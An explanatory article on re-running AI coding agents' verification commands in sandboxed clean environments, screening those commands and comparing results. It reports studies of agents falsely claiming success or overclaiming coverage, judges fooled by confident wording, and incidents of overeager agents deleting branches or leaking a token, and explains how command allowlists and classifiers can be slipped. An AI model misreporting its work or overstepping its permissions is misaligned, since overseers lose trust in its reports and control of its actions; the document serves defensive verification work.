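# Re-running the commands an AI agent offers as proof: screening, sandboxing, clean environments and comparing results

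## What is re-run, and by whom

Re-running an AI agent's verification command is a way to check the agent's report that it has finished a task. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal by taking actions, such as reading files, editing them and running commands, and uses the result of each action to choose the next. At the end it writes a report, which is sometimes wrong. After programming work, the report often names a command that should confirm the result. A separate process can run that command and compare what happens with what the agent predicted.

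Suppose a Python project has a function, `parse_date`, that turns text into dates but rejects "2028-02-29", although 2028 is a leap year. Someone asks an agent to fix it. The agent reports that the parser now works and offers the command `pytest tests/test_parse_date.py -q` as proof. The command should finish with exit status 0 and print "12 passed".

That line is a shell command. A shell is a program that reads such lines and starts the programs they name. Each running instance of a program is called a process. A process has two separate channels for printing text, standard output for results and standard error for warnings and error messages. When it ends, it returns a small integer, the exit status, to whatever started it. Zero conventionally means success and any other value means an error. O'Reilly's *Telling If a Command Succeeded or Not* gives the range as 0 to 255.

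The program in the example, pytest, is a test runner. It finds tests, runs them and counts how many pass. A test is a short piece of code that calls a function with a known input and checks the answer. One of the twelve might call `parse_date` with "2028-02-29" and check the date it returns. The path in the command selects one test file, and `-q` shortens the output.

A commit is a saved snapshot of a project's files, with an identifier for that exact version. A container is a group of processes that the operating system confines to their own view of files and network. It starts from a stored set of files called an image, so the same starting state is easy to reproduce.

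### The claim record

The agent's report is prose. A claim record puts the same statement into a form that a program can check:

```
result claimed:    parse_date accepts 29 February in leap years
version of files:  commit 4e1c9a7
command:           pytest tests/test_parse_date.py -q
expected status:   0
expected output:   12 passed
```

The first line states the claim that the other four are evidence for, and no machine executes it. Anyone who doubts the evidence will need this line to check that the evidence is relevant. For example, twelve passing tests about time zones would match the rest of the record but would not support a claim about leap years.

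The version ties the claim to one exact state of the files. In the monograph *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) warns against attaching a verdict to a branch name. The name refers to different versions of the files as work continues, so a pass given to earlier files can be wrongly applied to changed ones. In her scheme, any modification produces a new candidate and voids the old verdict.

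The command has to be exact, including its flags and path. Plain `pytest` would run every test in the project and probably print a different count. The last two lines are separate predictions because one can be right when the other is wrong. If the agent had deleted four tests, pytest would still exit with 0, but it would print "8 passed". The record includes only part of the expected output because pytest also prints the elapsed time, which changes from run to run.

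An agent can fill in such a record itself if the system it runs in requires one. The *Recipe Reference Guide*, which documents the goose agent's configuration files, describes a suitable mechanism in which the user supplies a schema listing the required fields and goose validates the agent's final answer against it. This validation ensures that the record is well-formed, but not that it is true. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) makes the same distinction, defining a claim as a structured assertion that the current state may satisfy the objective, and acceptance as a later judgment on that claim.

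The claim "It works correctly" can't be checked by re-running, because it names no program to run and predicts no output that an observation could contradict. In her own agent system, Jarmak rejects such acceptance criteria while dividing up the task, before work begins, and requires each criterion to name a command and an exit condition. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) describes an automated development process with a similar rule. Its evaluator must supply raw output and exit codes for every step, and "It worked" without output counts as a failure.

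### From record to verdict

The supervisor is the process that does the checking. It runs outside the agent's reach, so the agent cannot edit the supervisor's code or write its verdicts.

After receiving the claim record, the supervisor screens the command, deciding whether it may run before anything executes. A call to pytest on a file inside the project is an ordinary request, unless it is followed by a second command that uploads a file. Screening can't catch every problem, because pytest executes whatever Python code the test file contains, and the agent may have written that file.

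Next the supervisor builds a clean environment by starting a fresh container, copying in the files of commit 4e1c9a7 and installing the packages that the project declares. Nothing carries over from the agent's session. If the agent installed a date library by hand but didn't declare it, the tests that passed in its session will fail here. They should fail, because the next person to download the project would hit the same error.

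The command then runs inside a sandbox, which enforces limits on what it can read, write, contact or consume. Jarmak would limit running time, processor use, memory, disk and the number of processes, and deny network access unless the task needs a named service.

The supervisor captures both output streams while the command runs, then records the exit status and any limit that cut the run short. A machine-readable record can hold more detail. In *ExecCritic* (2026), a system in which coding agents repair their work from test results, the record for each test file includes the command, the return code, the test counts, the names of failed tests, and separate markers for timeouts and infrastructure problems. It also lists any flags the system removed from the command before running it, which is useful because the command that ran is then not exactly the one in the claim.

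When the agent's claim holds up, the comparison is simple. The reported exit code of 0 matches the new one, and the reported "12 passed" matches the last line of output. The supervisor marks the claim as confirmed, refuted or undetermined, using "undetermined" when, for example, a container image failed to download. It then discards the environment so that leftover files can't affect the next check.

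*Zero2Repo* (2026), a benchmark that asks agents to build whole software projects from scratch, carries out most of this sequence. After the agent submits, a runner copies the workspace into a fresh container with networking disabled, adds tests the agent has never seen, and runs them. The copy includes dependencies inside the workspace but not packages the agent installed globally or environment variables it set. The agent earns credit only if at least one test ran and every test passed, and *Zero2Repo* records infrastructure failures separately from faults in the agent's code. The main difference from the date-parser case is that *Zero2Repo* runs its own hidden tests, whereas a strict re-run executes the command the agent offered.

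### What a re-run is not

Reading the agent's log is the easiest substitute for re-running its commands. The log of the date-parser session may contain a genuine "12 passed", but the agent may have kept editing after it ran the tests, so that line can easily describe files that have since changed. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that a recognisable checking command followed only 6.2 to 13.6 per cent of detected editing turns before the next edit or the end of the run.

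The `/goal` command in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works from the log. The user sets a condition, and Claude keeps working while an evaluator model judges whether the condition has been met. According to Anthropic's documentation, the evaluator judges from what Claude has surfaced in the conversation and doesn't run commands. If the condition is that the date tests pass, the evaluator sees Claude's account of the tests.

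That also means asking another model to judge the work, and Jarmak objects to this practice in general. A second model's critique isn't external evidence just because a separate call produced it. Without an independent observation, the second model is drawing another inference from much the same record.

The objection has less force against a reviewer that can run things. Zhang and colleagues gave a separate critic model a fresh context, the task description and access to the agent's sandbox to run its own checks. Across seven coding models, the four versions of this review raised the share of tasks solved by an average of 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and 3.9 to 6.6 on SWE-bench Verified, two sets of programming tasks with automatic graders. The cost was at most 1.25 times the baseline. These gains matter to anyone who mainly wants better code, but they measure how much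 the work improved after the agent received the critic's findings, not how reliably the critic catches false claims. The critic also works in the live workspace, with whatever the agent left behind, and a model still decides what to run and how to interpret the result. In a re-run, the command and the predicted result are already written down, so an ordinary program can compare the prediction with the actual result.

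Asking the agent to check again changes even less about where the evidence comes from. Zhang and colleagues tested eight "completion gates", messages that reopen the work when the agent tries to finish. Average scores changed by +0.7 to +6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and by -0.5 to +6.2 on SWE-bench Verified. Results for individual models varied much more. One gate that asked for a run and a check raised Qwen3.8-Max's Terminal-Bench score by 12.0 points and lowered DeepSeek V4-Flash's by 10.7. Gates that rejected the completion outright raised costs to between 1.48 and 1.76 times the baseline. When prompted, the agent may well run pytest again and will sometimes find a real bug, but it does so in the same workspace and still reports the result itself.

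### Jarmak's contract and the division of authority

The agent produces the claim record after the work. Jarmak proposes pairing it with an acceptance contract, written before the work starts, that anyone can read without studying the checking software. Her example contract has six fields.

| Field | Value in Jarmak's example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Command | `verify-change` | Fixes the check before the agent's work has met a failure |
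| Expected | exit status 0 | Replaces "works correctly" with a condition a program can test |
| Required files | a JSON file of test results and a built package | Demands traces of the work the command should have done |
| Artifact rule | every required file exists and has content | Catches a command that exits with 0 after skipping the real work |
| Timeout | 12 minutes | Turns a command that never ends into a definite outcome |
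| Network | denied | Stops the result from depending on an outside service |

The contract for the date parser would be shorter, listing only the pytest command, exit status 0, a one-minute timeout and no network. Jarmak would probably add the number of tests, since she recommends checking an expected test count where the verdict depends on one. The contract also has whoever defines the task choose the command, so the agent can't pick an easy one.

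A contract of this kind is of little use if the agent can mark it fulfilled, so Jarmak divides authority among three owners. The agent owns only the proposed change. A sandbox controller owns the environment where the check runs, and only it can start a run. A release controller owns everything downstream, such as the main copy of the code, and changes it only after the sandbox returns an acceptable result. The agent therefore can't trigger a release by writing "passed" in a status field or leaving failed checks out of its report.

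In the date-parser example, the supervisor does the sandbox controller's job and issues the verdict. The release controller handles merging the fix into the main code. In Jarmak's design, if the sandbox image won't load, the controller records an infrastructure error, which blocks the merge but doesn't count against the agent. The controller may then try again.

The argument for the split rests mostly on design reasoning. Jarmak cites two sources for gating work on execution but grades both as directional and notes that neither is a controlled estimate of how much the gate helps. She also says that one of her own system's end-of-turn checks relies on a model to inspect the files, so it can only advise. She writes that refusing completion requires a command hook whose non-zero exit ends the turn.

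### Declared commands in existing tools

Claude Code can block completion in much this way with a hook, a script that the user configures to run at a set point in the agent's work. The TaskCompleted hook runs when an agent marks a task as completed. Anthropic's example script calls `npm test`, the usual test command of a JavaScript project. If the tests fail, the script prints a message to standard error and exits with status 2. Claude Code then leaves the task open and passes the message to the model. Replacing `npm test` with the date parser's pytest command gives a working re-run in about ten lines.

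The script checks only the exit status, so it would accept "8 passed" as well as "12 passed". It doesn't make a fresh copy of the project. According to Anthropic's documentation, hook commands run unsandboxed, though this appears in the entry on a different hook.

Other tools declare the commands as data. A3S's *Verification*, part of the documentation for the A3S Code agent system, describes commands that each have an identifier, a description, a flag for whether the command is required and an optional timeout. The runtime executes the commands and records their exit status and output. In goose, the checks are shell commands that run after the agent finishes and must exit with 0. If one fails and attempts remain, goose resets the agent's message history to its initial state and restarts the task.

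The program ai-dispatch coordinates several command-line agents. Its source code shows that it splits the declared command at the spaces and runs it without a shell, so characters that a shell would treat as instructions have no special effect. It collects both output streams, stops the command after 120 seconds and counts the check as passed if the exit status indicates success. A timeout counts as an ordinary failure.

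When the user declares no command, ai-dispatch picks one based on the project's files. For a Python project it picks `python3 -m compileall -q .`, which compiles the files but runs no tests, so a parser that still rejects 29 February can pass. If ai-dispatch doesn't recognise a project, it skips the check, returns success and prints a report that reads PASS, although it doesn't store a pass for the task. When a check fails, ai-dispatch stores the failure and prints a warning tagged `[VFAIL]`, but leaves the task's status at done.

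## Why an agent's own report is not enough

When ai-dispatch leaves a task at "done" after a failed check, anyone who looks only at the status sees only what the agent reported. How much this matters depends on how often such reports are wrong, which several studies from 2026 measured. They use two definitions of a wrong report, false success and overclaiming. Re-running a command works well for detecting false success but poorly for detecting overclaiming.

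### False success and overclaiming

False success occurs when an agent reports that it has completed a task but the actual state of the system contradicts the report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, while the database has no record of this.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines overclaiming as a final response in which the agent claims an action or a level of completion that is contradicted by evidence in its own context. The context is all the text available to the model when it writes the report, including the results of its earlier commands.

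Either error can occur without the other. Suppose the agent fixing the date parser puts its leap-year rule in a new file, and the project's settings make the version-control system ignore files with that name. The agent runs the tests in its workspace, sees "12 passed" and commits its work. The commit leaves out the new file without warning, so the parser crashes for anyone who downloads it. The agent's report that commit 4e1c9a7 fixes the parser is a false success but not an overclaim, because the agent did write the rule, run the tests and see them pass.

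Now suppose the commit is complete and the parser works. The agent adds that it read all six modules that call `parse_date` and that none of them needs changing, but according to its log, it opened only four. This is an overclaim even if the other two modules need no changes. It isn't a false success, since the system is in the state the agent described.

Some reports are both, for example when the agent's last test run printed "11 passed, 1 failed" and the agent reports twelve passes. Neither definition requires an intent to deceive, which helps anyone building a supervisor, because intent is hard to establish and a careless false report does the same damage as a deliberate one.

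### How often agents report failures as successes

Advani's clearest figures come from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps. At the end of a task, the agent can record success or failure in a database. Separate automatic tests check whether the data in the apps changed as the task required. Comparing the recorded status with the test results doesn't require interpreting the agent's prose.

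The published AppWorld results contain 8,190 runs by four models in four agent architectures (the programs that organise a model's planning and actions). Advani excluded two of the architectures because they write "success" whenever they finish, whatever the outcome. Advani also excluded 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without writing a status. Of the remaining runs, 1,879 failed, and the agent had reported success in 1,425 of those (75.8 per cent).

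This figure is a share of failures with an explicit status, not of all tasks, and it would be lower if it included the agents that stopped silently. The models (GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder) are also old. The share was still fairly consistent across them, from 67 per cent for LLaMA-3 to 89 per cent for DeepSeekCoder. It was higher on the easiest tasks (88.2 per cent) than on the hardest (70.1 per cent), so the false reports can't be put down simply to hard tasks. On easy tasks, agents that falsely reported success had made 23 calls to the apps on average, against 37 for agents that admitted failure, so many of them seem to have stopped too early.

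For newer models, Advani used tau2-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. These agents don't write a status, so Advani sorted 1,730 failures by the wording of the closing message and counted 616 false successes, about 36 per cent. A hand check of 200 labels agreed with 91.5 per cent of them. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13 per cent of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79 per cent. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it acts, but Advani found that it tended to use this reasoning to argue that an action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

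In the telecom tasks only 3 per cent of failures were false successes, compared with 45 per cent in the airline tasks. The simulated telecom customer can verify the state of the system independently, while in the airline and shop tasks only the agent can change anything. Independent checking may suppress false reports, but Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, and the evidence comes from a single domain with 15 false successes.

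### Why model judges were misled too

A model judge can assess a run from its transcript without executing anything, as the evaluator behind Claude Code's `/goal` does. Advani tested five such judges with five styles of prompt on tau2-bench and measured their AUROC, the probability that a judge ranks a randomly chosen false success as more suspect than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best result was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. The same judge scored 0.632 when given the full task specification, which the agent didn't have.

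The judges relied heavily on confident language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them scored transcripts with phrases such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness than transcripts in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of the outcome. Agents that wrongly report success use the same kind of language. The judges made poor use of the tool results in the transcript, which could expose the error.

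AppWorld agents write no closing message, so Advani showed the judges only the sequence of calls to the apps. The judges tended to rate longer and more complex sequences as complete, even when none of the calls changed any data. The best AUROC was 0.537, but a score near 0.5 is weak evidence against a judge. Advani was comparing false successes with failures that the agent had admitted, and a perfect judge of completion would mark both as failed and score 0.5. Scores far below 0.5 are stronger evidence, because they mean the judge tended to rate the false successes as more complete than the admitted failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.274 even with an explicit reminder that calls which only read data can't complete a task that requires a change.

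Advani instead trains a small statistical classifier on which words appear in a transcript. When it flags the most suspicious 10 per cent of tau2-bench runs, it finds 72 per cent of the false successes, compared with 13 per cent for the best judge. But half of its flags are false alarms, and it doesn't use the database either. For high-stakes uses, Advani recommends checking the transcript against the state of the environment.

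### The agent-loop experiment

Advani's judges used different models and prompts, but all of them worked from a record of the agent's run. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) keeps the agent the same and varies what the evaluator can see.

The agent worked on a small web app where customers sign up for a service, and its goal was to increase signups. In each cycle it proposed a change, and a gate either accepted the change into the live app or rejected it and restored the last accepted version. A simulator calculated the number of signups from whether the landing page had a clear call to action, how large the page was, how many steps signing up took and how long the text was. The agent had no access to the simulator, which ran in a separate container on a separate network. Before every run, Park and Choi confirmed that the agent could not fetch a secret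 string stored there.

The experiment compared three gates, with three six-cycle runs per gate, for a total of 54 cycles. The average starting point was 33.3 signups.

| Gate | Basis for accepting a change | Accepted changes with no gain or a loss | Highest signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own verdict | the agent's claim of improvement | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Separate judge | the files, the changes and earlier verdicts | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
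| Real state | the measured change in signups | 0%, by construction | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but signups stayed level or fell in 56 per cent of them. The gate based on the agent's own verdict therefore accepted everything, and the app lost 19 per cent of its best result on average.

In one run, the agent removed two unnecessary steps, rewrote the landing page and removed a verification step, which raised signups from 33 to 104. It then added customer praise above the signup button, an email field and a named testimonial. These additions sound like standard marketing advice, but each lowered signups, and the run ended at 91 signups. The agent described all of them as improvements.

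The separate judge was a stronger model than the agent, with instructions to demand evidence and reject by default. It filtered out many bad changes but also rejected 37.5 per cent of the real improvements. In one cycle it accepted a new page section as clean and helpful, and signups fell by 23 because the page had become too heavy. The judge could have worked out the page's size from the files, but not how strongly size affected signups.

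Park and Choi then ran a boundary task designed to remove the judge's disadvantage. The app had to meet five requirements that anyone could check in the files: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and between 40 and 80 words of text. This time the judge accepted no unproductive changes, so it did no worse than the gate that read the real state. The gate based on the agent's own verdict still failed because half of the changes it accepted brought no gain. Most of those changes were harmless polishing made after the app had already met the requirements.

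The experiment is a small pilot with one agent model, and Park and Choi call the manuscript a preliminary draft. The real-state gate accepts only changes that raise signups, so its zero error rate follows from its design and is not a finding. That gate's three runs ended at 92, 117 and 130 signups, and Park and Choi don't claim that the ranking of the gates would hold up in a larger experiment. The size of the effect also depends on how they weighted the four properties in the simulator. The experiment does support the contrast between the tasks, since the same judge did badly when success depended on something it couldn't see and well when it could see everything relevant.

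Fixing the date parser is closer to the boundary task. The tests contain the requirements, and a competent judge who saw the real pytest output would probably reach the right conclusion. The supervisor helps by obtaining that output without relying on the agent. But checking the real state can still mislead. The real-state gate also rewarded removing email verification, because it counted signups without checking whether they were genuine. A supervisor that counts passing tests would also miss anything the tests don't cover.

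### OverclaimBench

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to measure overclaiming on tasks that agents could complete, with no broken tools or missing files. The agents had to review a collection of files in each of five scenarios: planning a software team's next block of work, vetting mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. The files for each scenario fitted into every model's context window.

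The benchmark tested eight commercial models in their makers' own command-line tools and four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in Claude Code. Each model ran 20 times per scenario, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code scenarios, which left 1,140 runs. The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped their review.

Smyth and colleagues measured coverage from the agents' tool output. They counted a file as touched if the output contained any line unique to that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 774 runs, or 67.9 per cent. A judge model then compared each report with the list of touched and untouched files.

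| What the report conveyed in the 774 incomplete runs | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim of a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| No such claim, but no mention of the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| An admission that the review was incomplete | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call the reports in the top two rows misleading, and these make up the paper's headline figure of 80.4 per cent. Only the 52.8 per cent in the top row are overclaims in the strict sense. The distinction matters for comparing models, because Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in just 9.8 per cent of its incomplete runs but did not mention the gap in another 65.9 per cent. The misleading share ranged from 59.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna.

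Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the material to test whether agents skip only files that don't matter. Agents missed 58.2 per cent of the defects in runs where they explicitly overclaimed, compared with 32.4 per cent in runs where they touched every file. They missed even more, 76.8 per cent, in runs where they admitted their gaps, but readers of those reports at least had a warning.

A further 1,200 runs with six of the models tested whether delegation helps. Agents covered more files when they had to hand parts of the review to subagents, which are additional agents they start themselves. Incomplete reviews were still misleading in 83 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the model.

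These rates don't measure how often agents overclaim in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and spread the evidence across files partly because simpler material didn't reliably produce overclaiming. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison against Anthropic's models. The coverage measurement is much more reliable because it comes from the tool records and doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

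### Real sessions and system cards

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 everyday sessions between developers and coding agents in 1,639 projects. With the help of a language model, they extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In 22.58 per cent of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too early. For example, an agent might report that a deployment had succeeded, and the next turn would show that it hadn't.

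The 22.58 per cent figure is a share of episodes, not of sessions. It counts only errors that developers noticed and complained about in the chat, so it leaves out false reports they believed and errors they fixed without comment.

Agents seem to be improving more slowly at reporting their work accurately than at other things. Tang and colleagues found that such episodes became less frequent per user message between February 2025 and April 2026, but the proportion involving misreporting rose. The rise is statistically significant only when they pool sessions in code editors and on the command line. The proportion also rose within each group, but those rises could be due to chance.

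AI companies also look for this problem and report on it in system cards, which describe a developer's tests of a new model. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. The quoted passages show that both companies know of the behaviour, but not how common it is.

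Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often complies when a system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions to the model) requires it to assert claims it can identify as false. Misreporting work without such an instruction is a different failure, but both are reasons not to treat an agent's own report as evidence.

OpenAI had already tried to correct false claims in an earlier model, o3. Smyth and colleagues recount that OpenAI blamed graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful during training, and that it reported reducing the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48.4 per cent of the OverclaimBench runs where their review was incomplete. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training still rewards the appearance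 of completion, though they did not test this.

### Which errors a re-run can catch

A false test result is the easiest error for the supervisor to catch by re-running the command, whether the agent misread the output, changed the code after the test or invented the number. Re-running also reveals any files missing from the commit, because the supervisor starts from the commit rather than the agent's workspace.

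Re-running a command can catch other false reports of success only if the command checks the right thing. A command that looked up an airline refund in the booking database could reveal that the refund never went through, while the tests in `tests/test_parse_date.py` could not.

Re-running commands cannot reveal that the agent never opened two of the modules. Running pytest again tests the files as they are now, but it cannot show whether the agent read them, because reading a file leaves its contents unchanged. To check the agent's claim that it read them, someone has to compare its report with a log of what its tools returned, as Smyth and colleagues did. The agent must not be able to edit that log, and even a complete log shows only that the text reached the model, not that the model took it into account.

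A re-run can also confirm a result that the agent never observed. Suppose the agent fixes the parser correctly, skips the tests and reports that it ran them and saw "12 passed". The supervisor runs the command, gets twelve passes and confirms the claim record. The false report doesn't matter to someone who only wants a working parser, but it does matter to someone deciding how much unsupervised work to give the agent next, and they can't learn of it from the supervisor's verdict.

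## Deciding whether the command may run

To reach a verdict, the supervisor must run a command the agent wrote, and it runs that command with its own privileges. These may include downloading private packages, storing verdicts and reading other projects on the same machine, even if the agent can do none of this. A carelessly or maliciously written command could misuse any of these privileges.

An agent can write such a command without bad intentions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it may be overeager, misjudge what an action will affect, pursue a goal of its own, or follow instructions that someone planted in a file or web page (prompt injection). In Anthropic's internal incident log, one agent deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster.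 Anthropic attributes both to overeagerness.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold shared computer time. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user had no permission to write to the billing file, which was in the same directory, but named it as the output file, and the compiler overwrote it.

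Having the compiler check the file name doesn't work, according to lecture slides from Aarhus University (2023). Users can have good reasons to write to other directories, the billing file isn't the only sensitive one, and the compiler's author can't foresee every directory that will need protection. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own licence to write in the system directory.

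*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) formally defines an agent as a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for a user and the agent has permission to access that resource but the user doesn't. When a supervisor re-runs an agent's command, the agent takes the user's role in this definition and the supervisor takes the agent's. If the supervisor can read a key for signing releases and the agent can't, re-running any command that reads the key makes the supervisor a confused deputy.

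*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences between Hardy's case and the modern one. A language model's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, authority passes through a chain of people, agents and services, and the hostile request arrives inside a document or message. A supervisor with fixed rules removes only the first difference. Suppose the agent fixing the date parser reads a web page that tells developers to run a setup script before the tests, and copies the command into the claim record. The supervisor then receives the command with no record that it came from a web page.

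### Screening the date-parser command

For the command in the running example, screening might produce this record:

```
text:       pytest tests/test_parse_date.py -q
arguments:  ["pytest", "tests/test_parse_date.py", "-q"]
program:    /opt/venv/bin/pytest
rule:       pytest, one path under tests/, optional -q
effects:    writes in the workspace
decision:   allow
```

The supervisor first parses the text into a program name and its arguments. Splitting at every space, as ai-dispatch does, works for this command but would break up a quoted argument that contains a space, so the parser has to follow the shell's quoting rules.

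It then refuses any syntax outside a small grammar. Shells treat many characters as instructions: `&&` and `;` introduce another command, `|` sends output to another program, `>` writes to a file, `$(...)` runs a command and inserts its output, and `*` expands into the names of matching files. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, the company's coding agent, Codex, splits a script into separate commands only if it consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. If the script contains anything more complicated, such as a variable or a loop, Codex treats all of it as a single call to the shell, so a rule that allows `git add` doesn't cover a script that includes it. Claude Code also splits compound commands and, according to Anthropic, asks for approval if it can't fully parse a command or if the command is longer than 10,000 characters.

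A supervisor can be stricter than either tool and accept only commands that run a single program with plain or quoted arguments. An agent with two commands to offer can submit two claim records. Under this stricter grammar, the supervisor will reject some harmless commands, such as a test run piped into another program to shorten its output, but such a pipeline can also hide a failure.

Like ai-dispatch, the supervisor should then start the program directly, without a shell, using the argument list it has checked. Suppose the agent had added `&& git push` to the command and a bug in the screening let it through. A shell would run the tests and, if they passed, push the code to a remote server. If pytest were started directly, it would look for a file named `&&` and stop with an error. A shell would also parse the command a second time, and any difference between its parsing and the supervisor's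 is a gap in the screening. Direct execution doesn't give this protection if the program is itself a shell or a language interpreter, since it may run one of its arguments as code.

To run `pytest`, the system searches the directories listed in the PATH variable and runs the first match, so an agent that could change PATH could change which program runs. The supervisor should use its own PATH, follow any links to the real file and record the full path. Claude Code asks for approval when a command changes PATH, even if the rest of the command only reads data.

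Next, the supervisor compares the command with an allowlist, a list of what it may run. A rule that names only the program is usually too broad. Claude Code's rule `Bash(git *)` allows both `git log`, which displays a project's history, and `git push`, which sends changes elsewhere. `Bash(git log *)` allows only `git log`. Because these rules match text, `Bash(ls*)`, with no space before the asterisk, also matches `lsof`, a different program. Codex avoids this mistake by comparing whole arguments. Its rules can also include examples of commands that should and shouldn't match, and Codex checks these examples when it loads the rules.

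Codex rules match only the beginning of a command. That would be too loose for pytest, which has options that load plugins or write reports to a chosen file, so the rule in the record above allows only one path and one option. Someone building a supervisor also shouldn't copy Codex's rules unchanged, because a Codex rule marked "allow" lets the command run outside the sandbox.

The supervisor also sorts commands by their effects: reading only, writing in the workspace, using the network, or doing something irreversible. It can't work out the category from the command's text, so whoever writes an allowlist rule has to assign it. The date-parser command counts as writing in the workspace because pytest normally writes cache files. Anthropic uses similar distinctions for Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions before they run. By default, auto mode allows file operations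 in the working directory and installing declared dependencies. It blocks deploying to production, sending sensitive data to outside services, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session.

The remaining step is to allow the command, refuse it or ask a person. A reasonable policy would allow listed commands that read or write only in the workspace, refuse network access unless the acceptance contract names a service, and never automatically allow a command with irreversible effects. When several rules match, Claude Code and Codex apply the strictest one, so a narrow permission can't override a broad prohibition.

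### How much a person's approval adds

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so Anthropic also had a research vendor run a controlled test. The vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding session and replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it, whereas auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The testers rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

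Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. But the 17 per cent figure is hard to attribute to fatigue. People may be more attentive when a supervisor rarely interrupts them, but its design shouldn't depend on them catching much.

When checks run unattended, there may be nobody to approve a command. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode handles this by refusing every action that would otherwise cause a prompt. A supervisor can also refuse the command and save the question for later.

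### Allowlists, denylists and classifiers

An allowlist permits only the commands on it, while a denylist permits every command except those on it. A model-based classifier is a language model that judges each command, usually with some knowledge of the task.

| Method | Harm it misses | Harmless commands it refuses | Same answer every time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Harm done by a listed command | Anything unlisted, however safe | Yes, while the rules stay the same |
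| Denylist | Anything unlisted, or a listed command in another form | Safe uses of a listed command | Yes, while the rules stay the same |
| Model-based classifier | Commands whose effect or authorisation it misjudges | Safe commands that look risky | Not guaranteed |

Denylists are the weakest choice for a supervisor because there are many ways to invoke the same program. Anthropic's documentation says that a deny rule for a shell command "isn't a security boundary around the program". Denylists are still convenient for blocking a few known hazards within a broader permission.

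Allowlists fail when people make them too broad. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 5 per cent of active command-line users of Claude Code had allowed every shell command, and another 43 per cent had allowed whole interpreters such as Python. Allowing an interpreter is nearly as permissive as allowing every command, because an interpreter will run any code it receives. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that "a sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with the word "python". Claude Code suspends such rules in auto mode, though Anthropic says its list of them can't be complete.

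An overly narrow allowlist blocks harmless commands. One of OpenAI's example rules covers `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed change on GitHub, but doesn't match the same request when an option comes before `view`. A supervisor can tolerate this because the agent can resubmit the command in the expected form.

Classifiers can handle commands that nobody anticipated. In Anthropic's classifier, a fast filter flags suspicious actions, and the model then reasons about the flagged ones. In a test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier, the complete system blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff. It missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17 per cent of 52 real overeager actions. The last figure is imprecise because it represents only about nine misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger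 but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

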